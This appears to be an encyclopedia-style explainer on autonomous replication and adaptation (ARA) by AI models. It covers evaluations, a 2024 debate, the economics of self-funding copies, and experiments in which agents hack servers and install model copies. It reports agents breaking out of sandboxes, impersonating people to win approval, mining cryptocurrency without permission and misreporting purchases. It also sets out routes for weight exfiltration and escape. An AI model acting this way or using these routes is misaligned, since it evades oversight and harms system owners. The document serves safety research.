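# Autonomous replication of AI models as a threat, compared with AI subverting human institutions

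## What autonomous replication means and how the dispute over it began

Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the ability of an AI model to obtain resources, make working copies of itself and adjust to obstacles without human help. AI researchers use the term both for a capability they can test and for the danger that copies of a model might run on the open internet, pay their own costs and start new copies as fast as people remove the old ones. Some researchers think such a population of copies would be a point of no return. Others think the focus on ARA draws attention away from a worse problem, institutional subversion, in which AI systems turn a government, company, army, court or AI laboratory away from its legitimate purposes, often by abusing access that people gave them. The term dates from 2023, and the dispute over how much ARA matters began in 2024.

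A model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the output is useful. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a model is called inference. For a large model, it requires specialised processors that cost money by the hour, so a copy of the weights on a disk does nothing until a person or an AI pays to run it.

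Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the owner's systems, whether by a foreign spy, an employee or the model itself.

A model on its own can only respond to prompts. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, through a program usually called scaffolding. The scaffolding gives the model a goal, then repeatedly prompts it for an action, carries out the action and returns the result. ARA requires an agent, because a model without tools cannot take steps such as renting a server.

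### The parts of the definition

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, counted a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

- earn money, by freelance work or by cybercrime, for instance;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- put its own weights and scaffolding onto new machines, and improve itself;
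- notice that a plan is failing and switch to a different one.

Copying is only half of one item on the list, although the whole set is named after it. Survival isn't listed separately, but it follows from the other items. A copy keeps running if it has an income and can move when a hosting company closes its account.

Computer worms are a useful comparison because they are very good at copying themselves from machine to machine. A worm is a small file that runs on ordinary computers, whereas a large AI model needs expensive hardware. A worm also gets resources, though crudely, by using the machines it infects without paying for them. Some worms even bring in money. WannaCry, a ransomware worm, struck Britain's National Health Service in 2017, and *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) cites a cost to the health service of £92 million. WannaCry demanded payment from its victims,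 but any ransom went to the people behind the worm, and the worm itself could not spend it on servers.

The larger difference between worms and models capable of ARA is the ability to adapt. A worm gets in through flaws its author knew about, and once the owners of the remaining machines fix those flaws, it cannot spread further until a person rewrites it. Some worms alter their own code to get past antivirus software, but only by rules the author wrote beforehand. A model capable of ARA would read the error message from a failed attempt and try something else. The history of worms therefore shows fairly well how copies spread, but it is a poor guide to what happens after defenders respond.

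The four abilities help sort borderline cases. Suppose a model copies its weights to a second server and starts them there because a researcher told it to. That is replication, and it may be an informative test, because ARA requires that step. But the researcher supplied the goal and the server, and the copy stops when the researcher switches it off. The model has earned nothing, and it hasn't had to adapt unless something went wrong along the way.

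Suppose a company gives its agent a payment card and tells it to rent servers whenever demand rises and start more copies of itself on them. This agent gets computing power, installs copies and works around failures, so it might well be *capable* of ARA. But it isn't replicating autonomously, because the company pays, holds the account and can cancel the card. One commenter in the 2024 debate called this "non-autonomous replication and adaptation" and predicted that it would come first. The commenter also thought that companies running such agents would compete away the profits an ownerless copy would need to keep running.

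In the full case of autonomous replication, a copy of an AI model earns enough money to keep itself running. The copy starts from weights that somebody leaked or that a hobbyist downloaded from a public site. It sells its work online under an invented name, rents a server with the proceeds and starts a second copy there. When one host removes it, it finds another. This can continue without any human wanting it to. If new copies start at least as fast as takedowns remove old ones, the population sustains itself, which is the outcome that worries people concerned about autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

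### Four things that "rogue AI" runs together

By autumn 2026 the press was using "rogue AI" for a series of incidents, most of which had little to do with replication. In the essay *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (9 October 2026), Sourbut distinguishes between breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration by an insider.

Breaking in means getting unauthorised access to someone else's computers, by technical means or by tricking people. Human criminals do it every day, and Sourbut treats it as a fact of life that costs trillions of dollars a year but is still largely manageable. Breaking out means that an agent gets out of the sandbox, the closed test environment where its developers meant to keep it. In a full escape, the model's weights leave too, and a copy runs on hardware that the developer doesn't control. Infiltration means that an AI system stays where people put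 it and misuses the access that comes with its job. Sourbut says that breaking in and breaking out have already happened, while full escape and infiltration are hypothetical, though perhaps not far off.

The best-known incident, and his running example, is the attack on Hugging Face, a public repository of machine-learning tools, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI had set the agents cybersecurity tasks in separate sandboxes, and some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. The Indian Express reported in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that the agents found a way to communicate, divided up the labour and reached the wider internet. Many of them then arrived at Hugging Face while looking for information that would help them finish the tasks or get around the evaluation. The agents had therefore broken out of one system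 and into another, but they had not replicated themselves. OpenAI had started the hundreds of copies that were running at once, for its own evaluation and on its own account. The incident is evidence about containment and hacking skill rather than an example of a model supporting itself.

In other cases, the models did not even break out. In Mint's *A user’s guide to the universe of rogue AI bots*, Sam Schechner and Robert McMillan sort the incidents into personas such as the burglar, the impersonator and the escape artist, and note that in many incidents the testers had given the models internet access from the start. One persona comes from a test at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Mint, an Anthropic model there created false accounts and impersonated real people to get a human to approve what it was doing. Fortune (2026) also quoted someone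 who objected to the word "rogue" itself, saying that in one Anthropic case the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That is a fair complaint about motive, but it matters less for classifying the incidents, because a break-in still counts as one when a human set the task.

ARA doesn't correspond to any one of the four categories. A model can get loose on the internet through a full escape, but an open-weight model doesn't need to escape because anyone can download it. An escaped copy that cannot earn money or find new hosts will run only until its hosting bill goes unpaid. Infiltration belongs with the rival worry, institutional subversion, and can succeed without the model copying itself.

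### The 2023 evaluations

The term ARA came from safety testing. ARC Evals, a group within the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had examined a pre-release version of GPT-4 at OpenAI's invitation. The group published its wider findings in July 2023 and later took the name METR. Kinniment and colleagues thought existing benchmarks, which mostly posed short, self-contained questions, revealed little about what a model could do in the world over many steps. They built four agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, and gave each twelve tasks.

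The easiest task was to find a password in a computer's files. Harder ones included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing an open-weight model on a rented server, and writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine reboots. Two came close to the difficulty of ARA: retraining a small open-weight model to handle longer texts, and obtaining a consenting student's university login with a deceptive email. Human overseers watched the runs, intercepted emails and simulated the replies. When a model refused a step, the overseers replaced the refusal with a sentence of agreement and let it continue, so that the scores would measure its ability and not its willingness.

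The four agents succeeded in only 9 of 48 runs. All four found the password, two placed a phone call through an online service, two looked up an Austrian election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read stories on the BBC's site. None completed any of the other eight tasks. The agents often made sensible plans but did not get past the first real difficulty. They repeated failing commands, invented results, or failed to pass on a password that a sub-agent would need. In the email task, one GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions, researched a different person with the same name, produced an unconvincing web page and got stuck clicking the wrong button. The Claude agent, told to make sure that its scaffolding always restarted, ran a command that would have killed the agent if the real scaffolding had been on that machine.

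Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were "far from capable of ARA", but cautioned that better scaffolding or further training might produce a much stronger agent from the same model. For example, the released GPT-4 completed a few more of the tasks than the pre-release version, although OpenAI had tuned it to be helpful and harmless, not to replicate. They also warned that their tests gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, meaning models with roughly a hundred times as much effective computing power. That warning has held up better than the scores, since the models tested are now three and a half years old and later replication tests have had very different results.

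### A benchmark or a threat model

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a score. Its makers hope the score tracks something they care about, but the tasks need not resemble the harm. A threat model describes how the harm comes about, including who or what causes it, by which steps and under which conditions. Bales defines one as a systematic assessment of particular mechanisms by which AI might lead to catastrophe, and compares the exercise to NASA's study of how a space mission could fail. The engineers have to show only that a failure is plausible enough to be worth exploring or guarding against, not that it will occur.

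Kinniment and colleagues chose twelve benchmark tasks that they believed to be easier than ARA. An agent that fails most of them therefore almost certainly can't manage ARA, but one that passes them all might still fail in the real world. A few months later, the survey *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023) described success on almost all the tasks as a requirement for ARA capability rather than proof of it.

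Their definition also fits this purpose. It leaves out the ability to escape from a developer because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk after the weights had been leaked or stolen. That omission is sensible for a benchmark, but a threat model has to explain how the weights got out. It also has to explain how the copies find customers, what the police do about them, and how this leads to a catastrophe.

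The 2023 report also contains the beginnings of a threat model. Kinniment and colleagues ask what such a system could do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. It might make more copies of itself, train more capable successors, get better at designing biological weapons, or carry out blackmail and ransomware attacks at enormous scale. They don't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is or discuss what defenders would be doing in the meantime. Later writers tended to focus on the threat. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) introduces ARA simply as a "threat model" that METR proposed. It also quotes a variant from Anthropic that puts more weight on offence, listing exploiting security flaws and deceiving humans alongside gathering resources and surviving without human intervention.

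A developer can have good reason to test for autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), as a convenient warning sign of general autonomy, while believing that a population of ownerless AI copies will never pose much of a threat. A high score is not by itself evidence that such a population would survive, let alone take over.

### The 2024 exchange

On 31 May 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, that the field was neglecting autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), one of the main dangers. Segerie, who did the work at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris, held that once an open-weight or leaked model could earn enough to keep running and evade shutdown, getting rid of it would demand greater sacrifices than any society would accept. Competition among the copies would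 then favour those best at preserving themselves, and eventually those inclined to take over. He gave a 60 per cent probability that ARA with full adaptation, meaning copies that can hide and resist shutdown, would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control. He did not expect the earliest such systems to kill everyone, and he allowed that people might be able to stop early versions because they were not intelligent enough. He thought such systems might arrive in six months or five years, and he wanted a non-proliferation treaty before then.

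The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied beneath the post that he thought the opposite. For models around or slightly above the human level, he wrote, ARA "seems overrated" compared with threats that involve subverting key human institutions. He compared copies struggling at the fringes of society, with little computing power, to the millions of possibly misaligned models that people would meanwhile be deploying on purpose, some of them for work as sensitive as improving AI itself. He made an exception for superintelligences, whose autonomous replication he agreed would be "pretty terrible". He said researchers had introduced ARA mainly as a benchmark, because it was concrete and easy to measure, and people had then lost sight of the difference between a benchmark and a threat model. Ngo reported that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2023 report, regretted how far people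 had come to treat ARA as a threat model in its own right. Ngo's history accurately describes what the twelve tasks were for, but his account of Paul's regret is second-hand, and the report's passage about millions of copies shows that its authors had more than measurement in mind.

Neither man gave up his main point, but their views moved closer during the thread. Segerie conceded that some of his language had been too strong, including the line that without a treaty "we are screwed", but he maintained that ARA agents might be very hard to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, mostly agreed with Ngo but thought ARA was a reasonable threshold for putting a rough limit on danger, since a model that can't manage it probably can't do much direct harm either. Ngo agreed that falling short of it rules out most danger, but said this is because the bar is low. He thought the plausible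 catastrophes require expert or superhuman hacking, which is much harder than renting a server.

Hjalmar Wijk, who had co-written the 2023 report, defended a more limited claim than Segerie's. He thought that rogue AIs of roughly human ability might be difficult to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. He explicitly did not claim that they could match a well-funded laboratory's computing power, or that these skills alone would create a risk of takeover. His position is compatible with almost everything Ngo wrote, because a population of AIs could be impossible to eradicate and still not matter very much, as is the case with many computer viruses.

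Autonomous replication would matter if the agents grew in ability or ambition. Épiphanie Gédéon saw the disagreement as being about whether such agents would level off or keep improving and drift towards takeover, and how long a takeover would take after the first release. Gédéon was unsure whether they would level off, and could imagine an endemic population that stagnates permanently. A slow takeover was little comfort either, because even a barely adaptable first version might be extremely difficult to remove once released.

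## What a model needs to survive without human support

A population of AI copies has to get started and keep its machines running before it can become hard to remove. It could start in at least four ways, which differ in how capable the first model is and how long a human stays involved.

### How a population could start

The most direct way for a model to end up running without human support is for someone to set it up deliberately. A hobbyist could download an open-weight model, write scaffolding that prompts it to earn money and copy itself, pay for the first server and then leave it unattended. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that some developers may release such agents as open-ended experiments, much as Bitcoin began, rather than for profit. In early 2026, the developer Sigil Wen published code for what he calls an automaton. The agent is meant to pay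 for its own computing, improve itself and replicate, and by his description it stops existing if it cannot pay.

A stolen model could be better than any the hobbyist can download. A spy agency or criminal gang that steals weights presumably wants to use them, so theft alone doesn't produce an ownerless population. But stolen weights can leak again, and if they reach a public site, anyone with the hardware can do what the hobbyist did.

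A model could also escape. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, described one path in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. The model contacts an outside cloud provider and gets itself running there, either by paying for the service or by using the account of people who don't know it is there. It then hacks more hardware or finds money. To run elsewhere, it must first get its weights out. Models struggled with this in the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, which tests the skills that replication requires, whenever the simulated defences were realistic. Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks unauthorised copying is more likely inside systems that a company has already built to run powerful models, according to a TechCrunch interview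 relayed by the Albanian news site Albeu. A copy there needs no income because the company pays for the servers, but the company can also shut it down.

In the last route, which involves no theft or escape, an agent keeps running after the person who launched it loses interest or disappears. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach". The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes an imaginary "Agent A", an engineer's pet project that takes freelance programming jobs and puts the earnings into a cryptocurrency wallet. Its creator gives it $50 and walks away. It wins a $40 job, builds a web page, gets paid and looks for another job, spending money on inference throughout.

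I'd expect that route to be narrower than it sounds.

 

Owners tend to abandon agents that lose money, and those agents stop when the money runs out. A profitable agent gives its owner a reason to keep watching it, though it could still end up unsupervised if the owner died, went to prison, lost the passwords or never cared about profit. Agent A also runs on Anthropic's model and servers, so it has no weights of its own, and Anthropic could stop it by closing an account. To count as ARA, it would have to move to a model it can install itself.

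### Renting hardware

To run on a rented server, a copy needs a way to pay, an account that the host will accept and enough memory for the model, and it has to stay online. The AI Security Institute found that models were good at navigating computing providers' websites, picking a machine of the right size and sending cryptocurrency. They failed completely at its version of a Know Your Customer check, which banks and some other firms use to confirm that a client is a real, identifiable person. The institute expected later models to do much better, because image generators had improved since the test.

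Cryptocurrency avoids part of the identity problem. Whoever holds a wallet's cryptographic key controls the money, and no bank has to approve the holder. Qu and colleagues point to sellers of inference and server time that already accept such payments. But a copy limited to those sellers has fewer hosts to choose from and probably faces higher prices.

A model needs enough processor memory to hold its weights while it runs. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, a model with 40 billion weights fills all the memory of an 80-gigabyte processor, leaving none for the computation itself. Compressing the weights reduces the memory needed but usually lowers the model's quality somewhat.

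It is harder for a model to stay online than to get online. The models tested in RepliBench had trouble setting up deployments that would last. Even a well-funded copy depends on its host, and if the host shuts the machine down, the model survives only if another copy is running elsewhere or something restarts the first one.

### When renting pays for itself

According to Qu and colleagues, an agent funds itself when its expected revenue covers the cost of inference, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that only breaks even can keep one copy running, but it needs a surplus to add more.

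Suppose each copy earns r dollars an hour and costs c dollars an hour to run, and starting another copy costs K dollars, including deposits and failed installations. If N copies pool their money, they have N(r − c) dollars an hour to spare, which buys N(r − c)/K new copies an hour. The population grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69K/(r − c) hours, where the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. If r is below c, the copies stop running as their savings run out.

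As a hypothetical example, let c be $1 an hour, r be $1.20 an hour and K be $96. Each copy earns 20 cents an hour after costs, so it takes 480 hours, or 20 days, to pay for one new copy. The population doubles faster than that, in about 333 hours, or 14 days, because the copies pool their earnings and each new copy starts contributing at once. If every copy had to save up alone, doubling would take the full 20 days.

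If r falls to $0.99, the population shrinks, though perhaps slowly. A copy with $96 in savings loses a cent an hour, so it could last 9,600 hours (400 days), but it can't afford to replace itself. If each copy earned 21 cents more an hour, the population would double every fortnight. When earnings are this close to costs, rough estimates of what agents earn are therefore little help in predicting whether the population will grow or shrink.

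The formula also becomes unrealistic over long periods. Starting from a single copy, the first set of figures gives more than 80 million copies after a year. Long before that, the copies would compete with one another for customers and servers, which would lower r and raise c. Takedowns make the condition stricter still, because part of the surplus then has to pay for replacing lost copies.

### Hijacking hardware

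A copy that breaks into other people's machines doesn't have to pay for computing. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm and released it on an isolated laboratory network. It used an open-weight model small enough for one GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models. The worm ran the model on captured machines that had a suitable GPU, and weaker captured machines sent their queries to those. Because the victims supply the computing, Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost per new infection at zero. In the formula, c falls almost to zero, and the population no longer needs any income. Its growth is limited by how fast it can break into suitable machines compared with how fast the owners clean them up.

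The difficulty is finding suitable machines. The GPU in the experiment had 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, a newsletter on AI research. Home routers and security cameras have far less. The researchers put GPUs on the laboratory network, but on the open internet an agent would have to find vulnerable machines with powerful enough GPUs by itself, as The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* notes about a similar experiment by the research group Palisade Research.

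A model also needs enough bandwidth to copy its weights. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* puts the weight file in Palisade's experiment at about 119 gigabytes. Transferring it takes roughly 16 minutes over a data-centre connection of one gigabit a second, but more than 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second. Security specialists told Live Science that transfers of this size would look suspicious on a monitored network. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, thought a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much hardware for self-replication to be feasible at present.

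A copy could run on weaker devices, but very slowly. In October 2026 Anthropic researchers tried splitting a model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investor newsletter's account of the study, says that the boxes cost about $55 each and that the model had 26 billion weights. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. That comes to about 34,000 tokens a day, which a chatbot writing 60 tokens a second would produce in under ten minutes. A population of copies on such devices could persist and perhaps send the occasional email, but it would be far too slow for most paid work or to contend with an alert defender.

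Stolen hardware is also unreliable. The owner can switch it off at any time and has reason to investigate, because a large model takes up a processor bought for something else. Some agents have still used computing power without approval. In a December 2025 study described by Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba said that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.

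### Whether agents can earn money unaided

The best evidence on paid work comes from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, data analysis and software. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects worth more than $140,000 in total, an average of a little under $600 each. Human evaluators count a project as a success if the agent's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the benchmark came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Less than a year later, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5.

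The center also capped what each agent could spend per project, which allows a crude comparison of earnings with costs.

| Model | Success rate | Expected pay per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | about $37 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | about $48 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | about $92 | $150 |

The expected pay is the success rate times the average project value, so it assumes that the agents succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. Most attempts probably cost less than the cap, and an agent could do better by taking only the kinds of job it is good at, so the models may be near break-even or past it. But the benchmark supplied the projects, whereas a freelance agent would have to find clients, win bids and pay the platform's fees. Its reputation would also suffer quickly if five out of six clients rejected its work.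 All three models are also closed, so an ownerless copy could use them only as a customer of the companies that own them. Otherwise, it would have to earn money with a weaker open-weight model.

Running a business tests whether an agent can keep its affairs in order for months. Anthropic and Andon Labs have had versions of Claude run a small office shop since 2025. The first version lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, better models and tools largely ended loss-making weeks, and the shop expanded to New York and London. Humans still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agents from bad deals, including an onion contract that US law forbids. Most of the customers were Anthropic staff, who tried hard to cheat the shopkeeper but also gave it a captive market, which a copy without an owner would not have.

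By June 2026 Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson had said of the vending machine, "I don't actually think humans can do much better," though he was judging his own product. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which quotes him, also describes a trial in which about 25 journalists sent another Andon agent dozens of requests at once. The agent lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made and then bought everything the night before the event.

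Andon's shop in San Francisco has had a rougher start than the vending machine. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave the agent running it $100,000 and a three-year lease, and doubted its forecast of a profit within three months. Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* puts early revenue at only $2,000, based on press reports. The two human employees work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay, so the agent does not bear the full risk of its decisions.

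Simulations allow a cleaner measurement. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year and must deal with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported that when three models ran competing machines in a later test, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The gap is large, although the figures aren't directly comparable because competition lowers everyone's takings.

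In 2026 several projects tried making AI agents pay their own bills, with poor results so far. On the platform iLands, agents must pay for their own computing. Dagens PS's *AI föder AI, medan agenter tigger pengar för ”överlevnad”* gives the company's count of over 89,000 agents in early October and reports that 173 had gone dormant in September after running out of money. The small number of dormant agents doesn't show that the rest cover their costs, since an agent can run for a while on starting funds. One agent, Wren, offered a local newspaper a 700-word article for $75. At the end of September its log showed five days of resources left, and it had earned nothing. Another agent had spent two weeks trying to make its first $20.

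*Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with Wen, reports his claim that thousands of his automatons are running and that some use up $1,000 of server credit within minutes while competing for revenue. This is evidence of spending, not earnings, and Wen himself was buying more servers to host them.

The most useful figures come from a single blog, and nobody seems to have verified them. *79 days, $2,370 spent, $50 earned*, by samiopenlife, describes an agent with a budget of $30 a day that tried five sales channels, all of which failed within 40 days. Platforms suspended accounts, bids failed and no customers appeared. The agent spent $1.25 an hour and earned less than three cents. Qu and colleagues mention a more successful agent, also self-reported, that published over 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week. That is $1.19 an hour, close to the r of the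 illustrative example, but the figure covers only one week and leaves out costs.

There is still no well-documented case of an agent supporting itself for months through legal work without human help. Finding customers and keeping accounts open seem to be at least as big an obstacle as doing the work. Remote Labor Index results are improving quickly enough that doing the work may soon stop being the main obstacle.

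### The market objection

Even a very capable agent might not make a living, because of the competition from company-run agents that the commenter in the 2024 thread predicted. If an agent can earn more than its computing costs, a company can run the same agent and keep the difference. The company and its rivals will then rent more servers and start more agents, which lowers the price of the work and raises the price of servers until an agent's earnings only cover its computing costs. At that point, an ownerless copy has no money left to pay for more copies.

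The commenter did not find this very comforting, because company-run agents could grow in number and influence without ever reaching a point where anyone would stop them. But it is still a strong argument against ownerless copies, probably stronger than the commenter made it. Companies can use the best closed models, sign contracts, open bank accounts and buy computing in bulk. An ownerless copy has higher costs and a worse product, so it would already be losing money when the companies were breaking even.

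Rising computing prices would make it even harder for an ownerless copy to pay for its own computing. Clark summarises an argument by the writer Dwarkesh Patel that an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, should rent for over $250,000 a year if it could run a model as capable as a human software engineer. That is about $28 an hour, 15 times the spot price when Patel wrote. A copy running a weaker model that earned $2 an hour could pay today's rent but not $28. Patel expects such high prices to be temporary, but the copy would have to survive until they fell.

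However, competition takes time and does not reach every part of a market. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow line of work, or only some of the time. They also describe copies that pay part of their surplus to their developer as a kind of tax, and expect these to appear earlier than fully independent copies. If the developer took half the surplus in the illustrative example and spent it on something else, the doubling time would rise from 14 days to 28. A copy without an owner could put its whole surplus into growth, but this advantage matters little if the market objection is right and there is hardly any surplus.

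A better reply is that copies could run on stolen hardware. The objection depends on r falling to c, but c is almost zero for a copy on a hijacked machine, so it can survive on tiny earnings or none. Higher computing prices don't hurt it either, although they give owners more reason to guard their GPUs. This reply defeats the objection as the commenter stated it, but the population would then depend on a limited supply of badly defended machines.

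Crime could also raise r, since honest companies do not compete for income from ransom or fraud. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue may find that illicit work pays much better, even if its developer did not intend this. But criminals can run agents too, and Watkins regards them as the more realistic worry in the near term. They would compete with an ownerless copy for the same victims and vulnerable machines, and would have human accomplices to help them spend the money. The market objection therefore still applies, but less strongly, because human criminals want a return that justifies the risk of prison, while an ownerless copy could keep running on an income too low to interest a gang.

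## What replication experiments have shown

An AI model has to install a working copy of itself on hardware that nobody prepared for it, whether it pays for the machines or hijacks them. In the 2023 tests, no agent could install an open-weight model even on a rented server. Several groups have since tested models on harder versions of that task, and the results have improved quickly. In a test published in May 2026, a model with 27 billion weights took under three hours to break into three servers in turn and leave a working copy of itself on each.

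In these experiments, researchers often supply the most difficult part, such as an unlocked machine or the address of the next target. In some of the most striking runs, the model installed a different and weaker model, which could not have done what the original did. In nearly all the experiments, researchers also told the model to replicate, so the results measure whether it can, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

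### Copying onto a machine the researchers provide

In the easiest version of the test, researchers give an agent a computer and tell it to copy itself. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai tried this in December 2024 with two open-weight models, Meta's Llama with 70 billion weights and Alibaba's Qwen with 72 billion. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, across ten trials the Llama model produced a separate working copy half the time and the Qwen model 90 per cent of the time.

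The agents met obstacles such as missing files and conflicting software. They got past these by killing the conflicting processes, rebooting the machine or searching the system for information, whereas the agents of 2023 had often repeated the failed command. The team also tried two variations. In one, the agent had to notice that somebody was about to shut it down and copy itself first. In the other, it had to program its copy to make another copy.

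The task was easy, though. It took around 30 steps, most of them writing code or typing commands, which language models do well. The agent already had full use of the machine, so it didn't have to pay anyone or break into anything. Ten trials is also a very small sample.

In a larger study in 2025, the Fudan team found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate. Every system used the same general-purpose scaffolding, which the team published because earlier evaluations had given too little detail for others to repeat them. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that one Qwen model in the Fudan work, with 32 billion weights, had a 70 per cent success rate. The larger sample answers the complaint about numbers and shows that a fair share of ordinary models could replicate by 2025. But the task was still easy, since copying their own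 files and starting a second instance takes only modest system administration skill.

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench splits replication into 201 separate tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, exfiltrating model weights, installing copies on new machines and staying online. The seven leading models tested were poor at installing copies and had trouble staying online. In Recursive Replication, one of the harder tasks, an agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network, and a copy then has to do the same. The institute concluded that no model could yet perform every component, and it declined to claim that a model that could would be able to replicate from start to finish.

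In the RepliBench evaluation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of 20 families of tasks. The measure is generous, because a model gets credit for a task if at least one of ten attempts works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which reaches 50 per cent when p is only about 7 per cent. Whether ten attempts is a fair allowance depends on the step. An agent can retry a failed installation many times, but it may well get no second chance after failing to smuggle model weights past a company's monitoring.

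The institute later reported that success on its replication evaluations had risen from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. These evaluations test tasks separately, however, and a model that passes 60 per cent of them one at a time could still fail almost every time it had to do them in a row.

### Breaking in before copying

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying together. The agent had to take control of a second machine, copy a model and its scaffolding there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a query. Most runs took place on an isolated network inside one GPU server, where the target was a website with one planted weakness. The weaknesses were common types but easy to find, and the target had no other defences. The agent received its instructions in a single prompt, and no human took part after that.

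The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, with 22 wordings of the prompt. Some models often refused. The published success rates exclude those runs, but the last column of this table counts them as failures.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
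| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion weights | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion weights | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Leaving out refusals is reasonable when testing ability, particularly with open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. But it makes GPT-5.4 look more than twice as successful as it was in practice.

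Anthropic's Opus models went from 6 per cent (Opus 4) to 81 per cent (Opus 4.6) in nine months of releases. Each figure comes from only 36 runs, so the true rates are uncertain, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals, roughly 2 to 18 per cent and 65 to 90 per cent, are too far apart for chance to explain the difference.

The 81 per cent refers to Claude copying a Qwen model, not itself. An agent that reaches a closed model over the internet has no access to its weights, so the researchers put the weights of the larger Qwen model on the first machine for Claude and GPT to install. If the copy Opus 4.6 left behind had gone on to attack another machine, it would have done so with Qwen's abilities. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate what open-weight models may manage once they catch up.

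Most models broke into the target far more often than they left a working copy there. The larger Qwen model gained full control in 64 per cent of its runs and then handed the copying to a second agent, which found the model's files in only 26 per cent. An older Qwen model with 35 billion weights gained full control in 36 per cent of runs and never produced a copy. The targets were designed to be easy to break into, so these results don't show that hacking is the easy part on the open internet. But most of these agents still failed to install a large model on an unfamiliar machine.

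For a population to grow, the copies must also be able to copy themselves. When the researchers restarted each copy against a new target, the larger Qwen model's success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first step to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. At those rates, a chain with one attempt per step would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all three. A replicator in the real world could make repeated attempts. At a 6 per cent success rate, it would need to try about 17 machines as badly defended as these, on average, to make one copy. Whether it spread would depend on how many such machines it could find before somebody removed it.

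The run across three continents used the smaller, 27-billion-weight Qwen model. The researchers rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and started one agent on the Canadian server with one prompt. The agent broke into the American server, copied its weights and the prompt there, and launched a new agent. That agent did the same to the Finnish server, and the next did the same to the Indian one. Each server had a different weakness, and the prompt gave no hint of what it was. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped it.

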